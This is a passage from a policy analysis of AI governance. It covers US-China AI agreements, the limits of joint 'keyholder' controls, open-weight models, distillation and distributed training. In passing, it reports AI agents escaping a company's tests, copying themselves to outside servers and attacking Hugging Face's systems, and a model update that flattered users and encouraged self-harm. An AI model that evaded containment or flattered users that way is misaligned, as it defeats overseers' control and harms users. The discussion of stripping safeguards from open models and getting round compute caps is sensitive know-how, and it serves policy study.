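These proposals would mostly give states more information. None would let one state veto another's training run, but the United States would still oppose them if they led to a global authority. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, told the Council that the United States would not accept any "globalist scheme of control". He said that each country should regulate AI for its own people, according to Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). Russia's representative also wanted each state to decide its own controls.

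China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported more cooperation but criticised powers that try to keep their lead through monopoly. He objected to countries forming a "petty us-versus-them clique" in technology, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Forethought's group of American allies would fit that description fairly well.

In September, the United States, the intended majority owner of an "Intelsat for AGI", rejected global control, and the country the project most needs to include condemned exclusive clubs. Kratsios was speaking against global governance, which doesn't strictly rule out a project that the United States would dominate. But such a project would give four allies a veto over American decisions, and nothing he said suggests that the administration would accept that veto. The United States, China and Russia can also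 each veto any binding Security Council resolution.

Forethought expects political attitudes to change quickly if leaders come to believe that AI is about to rapidly improve itself. Countries that feared losing all their power might then make threats and accept terms that now seem absurd. This is plausible, though the same fear could just as easily push the leading country to continue alone.

### What the United States and China wrote down

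The day after the Security Council meeting, President Trump received the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, at the White House. The American fact sheet on the visit said that the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and had agreed to create a communication channel for incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same two points, so both governments put them in writing.

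InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the agreed channel had no start date, and that the White House had not said which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. Trump made clear that he was not offering joint control. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States would not put on the brakes, and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". He put the American lead at a year or more.

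On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US government announced new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies, which China opposed.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In the more general Chinese account, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global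 Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

Trump also announced "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. Trump gave no details of either.

| When | What the leaders agreed | In writing? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (Biden and Xi) | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes, in both governments' accounts |
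| September 2026 | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Yes, in both governments' accounts |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Yes, in both governments' accounts, but without operating details |
| November 2026 | Humans should take part in military decisions that AI makes | No, Bessent described it on television |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | No details, only Trump's remarks |

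The unwritten military agreement is broader than the one on nuclear weapons, but much harder to enforce. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) described the nuclear agreement as the first of its kind between the two countries. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how to check compliance with the military one. The two sides still have to decide which operations count as major and how much a person has to do, since an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice is technically taking part.

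Even a strict version of the agreement would restrain only machines that act without people. A president who personally ordered an automated army to attack, without anyone else's consent, would comply with it.

The incident channel could be more useful, although it gives neither country a veto. Suppose AI agents escape from an American company's tests, as OpenAI's did in 2026, and copy themselves to rented servers in China. American officials could not switch those servers off, but they could tell their Chinese counterparts which ones to look for. Without a trusted channel, China might mistake the intrusion for an attack. Both governments would have to agree in advance on what to report, such as stolen weights or agents running on the other country's machines, and have technical staff available to respond at any hour.

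## Open models, outside computing power and the case for many independent holders

Every control on models, chips and companies works only if the party it restrains has no good substitute outside the scheme. If five keyholders refuse to let a company run its newest model, they achieve little when the company can download another that is nearly as good. Even a treaty between the United States and China would do little about a group that could download a comparable system.

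How good the substitute has to be depends on what the party wants to do. A party that plans to take over a country with superior AI needs a better system than its opponents have, so a model that everyone can download isn't enough. Designing a pathogen requires only a model that is good enough for the task, even if thousands of other people have it too.

### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models from 2025. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o, a hosted model, after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

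Users of an open model can also delete any filters around it and retrain it to stop refusing requests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute reports that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of two Chinese open models' hacking abilities. In a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through, GLM-5.2 got as far as a Claude model released almost seven months earlier, at roughly half the cost. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to break through.

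The best open models are three to seven months behind the best publicly available closed models, depending on the test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared them on an index of general ability. On 3 December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

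The gap in hacking ability seems to be wider. AISI put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) put it at six to seven months, but used different tests, so the two results don't show whether the gap has grown since July. All these figures leave out models that laboratories have built but not released, so their real lead is probably longer.

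Keyholders who withhold a model because of its hacking abilities may therefore gain only about half a year before a similar model is freely available. AISI treats this period as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix flaws. It also warns that open models may not match the unusually large jumps of April 2026 on the same schedule.

Downloading a model is much easier than running it. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and that one recommended set-up uses 64 or more AI chips. Most people who download it can't run it on their own machines, but a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group could buy or rent enough chips.

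### Training on another model's answers

Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The developer needs the existing model's outputs but not its weights, so neither split models nor sealed hardware can prevent it. At GPT-5.6 Sol's launch price, 10 billion tokens of output would cost $300,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of building a leading system from scratch.

Elon Musk admitted under oath that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. This suggests that even a company capable of one of the largest known training runs found a rival's output useful, though it doesn't show how much the output helped.

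Distillation also weakens limits on training, because training the new model may take far fewer operations than training the old one did. Ansari points out that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for how much computing power they use. None has an independent technical way to check whether a developer has used distillation to stay below a limit.

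Keyholders can still keep a model inside the company so that outsiders can't get its answers. If open models owe much of their progress to distillation, which means training on another model's answers, restricting access to the leading closed models would slow open models and widen the gap between the two. If distillation contributes little, open developers will catch up whatever the keyholders decide.

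### Chips outside the scheme

Requiring several signatures to use a chip would not restrain a country that makes its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's Ascend chips, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 is at least as big as the largest site in mid-2026, Horinger can match at least 49,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, it could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in ten months or less. So an agreement without China could keep Chinese developers from matching the very largest runs, but not from repeating Grok 4's, which was the largest known run in mid-2026.

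Developers can also train a model on many small machines connected by the ordinary internet. *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, by Snewin, describes a public training run in which Pluralis, the company behind Unextractable Protocol Models, trained a language model with 7.5 billion weights on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards around the world.

The main obstacle was moving data between the machines. Without compression, sending one example through the whole model over a 100-megabit connection would have taken about three minutes, and training requires hundreds of thousands of such passes. Pluralis redesigned the model so that it could compress the data about a hundredfold. Machines also dropped out constantly, and at times some could combine their updates with those of only a tenth of the others in their group.

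This was an achievement, but the run was tiny by frontier standards. Snewin puts the 3090, a popular card, at 35.6 trillion operations a second. If each of the 1,700 machines had run one 3090 at 40 per cent of that speed, they would have needed about 650 years to do as much computation as Grok 4's training run.

The same compression methods are more worrying when used by someone with several data centres. With ordinary training methods, a cap of 1 gigabyte per second on all traffic leaving a group of chips could add more than three years to the training of a trillion-weight model. Pluralis compressed such updates 64-fold. Its method may not work as well on a model more than a hundred times larger, but if it did, exchanging updates would take 18 days and the cap would no longer prevent the run. Anyone who sets such a cap should first test it against compressed training.

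### Falling costs and fixed limits

A limit on training becomes less useful as developers learn to build equally capable systems with less computing power. One often-quoted figure seems to show this happening extremely fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

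This is the cost of running a model, not of training one. A developer can lower the running cost by spending more on training a small model. Prices also fall when chips improve or companies accept lower profits, but neither changes the number of operations in a training run.

Confusing the two costs could badly mislead a regulator. If the operations needed for a given ability fell 13-fold a year, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations would need fewer than 10²⁵ in about 11 months. If they halved each year, the same drop would take about 40 months.

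Fixed limits on training computation are a poor guide to a model's ability. In data that Epoch AI published in May 2026, the open model Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on an index of general ability and Grok 4 scored 147.4, too close to say that either is better. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and Grok 4 about 86 times as many, although it calls the Grok figure speculative. Better methods, better data and distillation can all reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability.

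Kimi K2.5 is below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, while the original GPT-4 from 2023, which scored only about 126, is above it. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act allows changes to the threshold but has no automatic formula for them, and that the computing used for frontier training has doubled about every six months. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶, as some researchers recommend, would keep the rule focused on the largest runs but miss more small, capable models.

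The 13-fold figure matters more for limits on running models. If the fall came entirely from needing fewer chips, work that takes 10,000 chips this year would take about 770 next year. A rule that required licenses only for very large clusters would soon no longer cover that work.

Cheaper closed models may also keep some customers inside the scheme. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, because closed models are getting cheaper too. This gives ordinary businesses a good reason to stay with a closed model, but price will matter much less to someone trying to avoid a veto.

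### The case for many independent holders

If outsiders will catch up anyway, it may be better to help them. On this view, many independent holders of capable AI are a better check on power than one system under joint control.

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, made this argument to the UN Security Council in September. "The biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI," he said, as reported in *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026). He worried that attackers could be better equipped than defenders, and that a handful of companies and countries could pull far ahead of the rest.

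Delangue was speaking from experience. When OpenAI's agents carried out about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face's systems, his staff first turned to closed models. Those models' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked his staff's requests, so they used a version of GLM-5.2 instead. A defender in that position also could not have waited for three of five keyholders to approve each request.

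Having many independent holders would also protect against abuse by the keyholders themselves. If the parties to a joint project colluded, or one of them seized it, nobody outside would have a comparable system. Forethought recommends sharing capabilities among several stakeholders to prevent AI-enabled coups. For example, a legislature or court with its own advanced AI could search a government's systems for secret loyalties without the government's help.

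Open weights do more to prevent control by a single party because nobody can recall them after release. The American order that shut down Fable 5 in June could not have removed an open model that a hospital had already downloaded. Casper and colleagues add that open release lets independent researchers study models close to the frontier, as they did with DeepSeek R1 in 2025.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restrictions may move risk instead of reducing it. People who can't get a model legally may use smuggled chips, unapproved tools or providers in countries with weaker rules, where regulators see less of what they do. Most countries can't train frontier models, and a study Gomes cites found that only 30 had public cloud regions with GPUs. For the others, an open model may be the only one they can adapt and run without a foreign company's permission.

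Some evidence suggests that restrictions move risk elsewhere, but it doesn't show that they fail overall. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. That is less than 0.5 per cent of the cost of the largest data centre known in mid-2026. Other smugglers may have escaped notice, but a restriction can still keep most chips from the people it is meant to exclude, even if some are smuggled to them.

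Gomes would let people share weights widely, but would have the chips that run them record and limit dangerous uses. This would keep more of the benefits of openness than a ban would, but it depends on the same condition as every other control. Much of the hardware doesn't exist yet, and people could run the weights on older chips that record nothing. Gomes also describes a more modest option: governments would restrict the models but subsidise access through monitored cloud services. That could work alongside joint control, and it would give poorer countries a reason to stay in the scheme.

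### The danger of one more copy

Each new holder may resist an abuse of power, but may also commit one. The unilateralist's curse concerns holders who mean well, and some holders will not mean well. If each holder independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is 0.5 per cent with five holders, 10 per cent with a hundred and 63 per cent with a thousand. An ordinary user is surely much less likely to cause one, but an open model can reach millions of users. If 3 million holders each had a 1 in 10 million chance, the yearly risk would be 26 per cent.

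Each additional holder probably brings less benefit than the one before. Going from one holder to five would make it much harder for anyone to dominate, whereas the thousandth holder would add little. This favours sharing the most dangerous capabilities among several accountable bodies rather than with everyone.

Open weights are also a weaker check on power than one might infer from the number of downloads, because downloading a model doesn't provide the chips to run it. A group may need only one running copy to misuse a model, but opponents of a company that runs the same model on 700,000 chips would need a comparable number to balance it. According to Epoch AI data that Gomes cites, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters, by performance, in 2025.

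Open models are also a weaker check on the leading developer because they lag behind. A three-month gap may matter little today, but if AI began to speed up its own development, the leader could gain a great deal in three months. Open models would then be furthest behind when people most needed them to resist a takeover.

### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides want to prevent one actor from dominating, but they disagree about whether giving many people capable AI creates a greater danger than it removes. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1* reports that the AI scientist Yann LeCun dismissed human extinction scenarios as largely invented and saw concentrated technological power as the concrete danger. Dario Amodei, by contrast, told the Security Council that the two main risks were misuse and loss of control, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief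 Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026).

LeCun also said that today's language models are not dangerous because they are not yet smart. The hacking tests make that claim hard to accept for computer security. The public evidence on biological weapons is less clear. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections because Claude Opus 4 might help with weapons. Kimi K2.5, which anyone has been able to download since early 2026, has a higher overall score than Claude Opus 4 on Epoch AI's index, but that score doesn't measure knowledge of biology. Even a year without an attack would be weak evidence of safety, because if the yearly risk were 10 per cent, there would still be a 90 per cent chance of no attack.

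Casper and colleagues report that modified versions of open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is strong evidence that publishing weights leads to serious crimes that the developer can't stop, though not that it leads to mass-casualty attacks.

The two sides also disagree about whether defence can keep pace with attack. Delangue says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Hugging Face's success doesn't settle the matter, because it is an AI company with skilled engineers, unlike most victims.

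| Disagreement | Evidence that would favour joint control | Evidence that would favour many holders |
|---|---|---|
| Which danger is greater? | Trials in which open models help untrained people with the hard steps of making a weapon | One developer pulling a year or more ahead, or armies replacing soldiers with AI that obeys one leader |
| Can defence keep pace? | Attackers using new abilities before most organisations have fixed the flaws | Ordinary hospitals and small businesses fixing flaws within the few months before open models catch up |

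Wide access may be easier to defend for models that find software flaws than for models that can help design diseases. Finding a software flaw also helps the owner fix it, and an update can reach millions of machines in a day. But a vaccine can take far longer to make and distribute than a pathogen takes to spread.

Developers might be able to separate dangerous capabilities from useful ones before they publish a model. Casper and colleagues describe studies in which removing dangerous biology from the training data greatly reduced a model's knowledge of it, though one attempt with gpt-oss did not work. They are less hopeful about computer security, where attack and defence rely on much the same knowledge. Developers of closed models could instead offer vetted defensive organisations a version with fewer restrictions. That would have helped Hugging Face in July, but the developer or its government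 could withdraw access at any time, so defenders would still want an open model in reserve.

A developer could also release a model in stages, starting with a hosted version that it can still withdraw and publishing the weights only after people have had time to look for dangerous uses. Nobody can undo that last step, so it is the natural place to require several approvals. But the best open models now come from Chinese companies, so even if five American keyholders refused to let Amazon publish Ergo's successor, anyone could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro.
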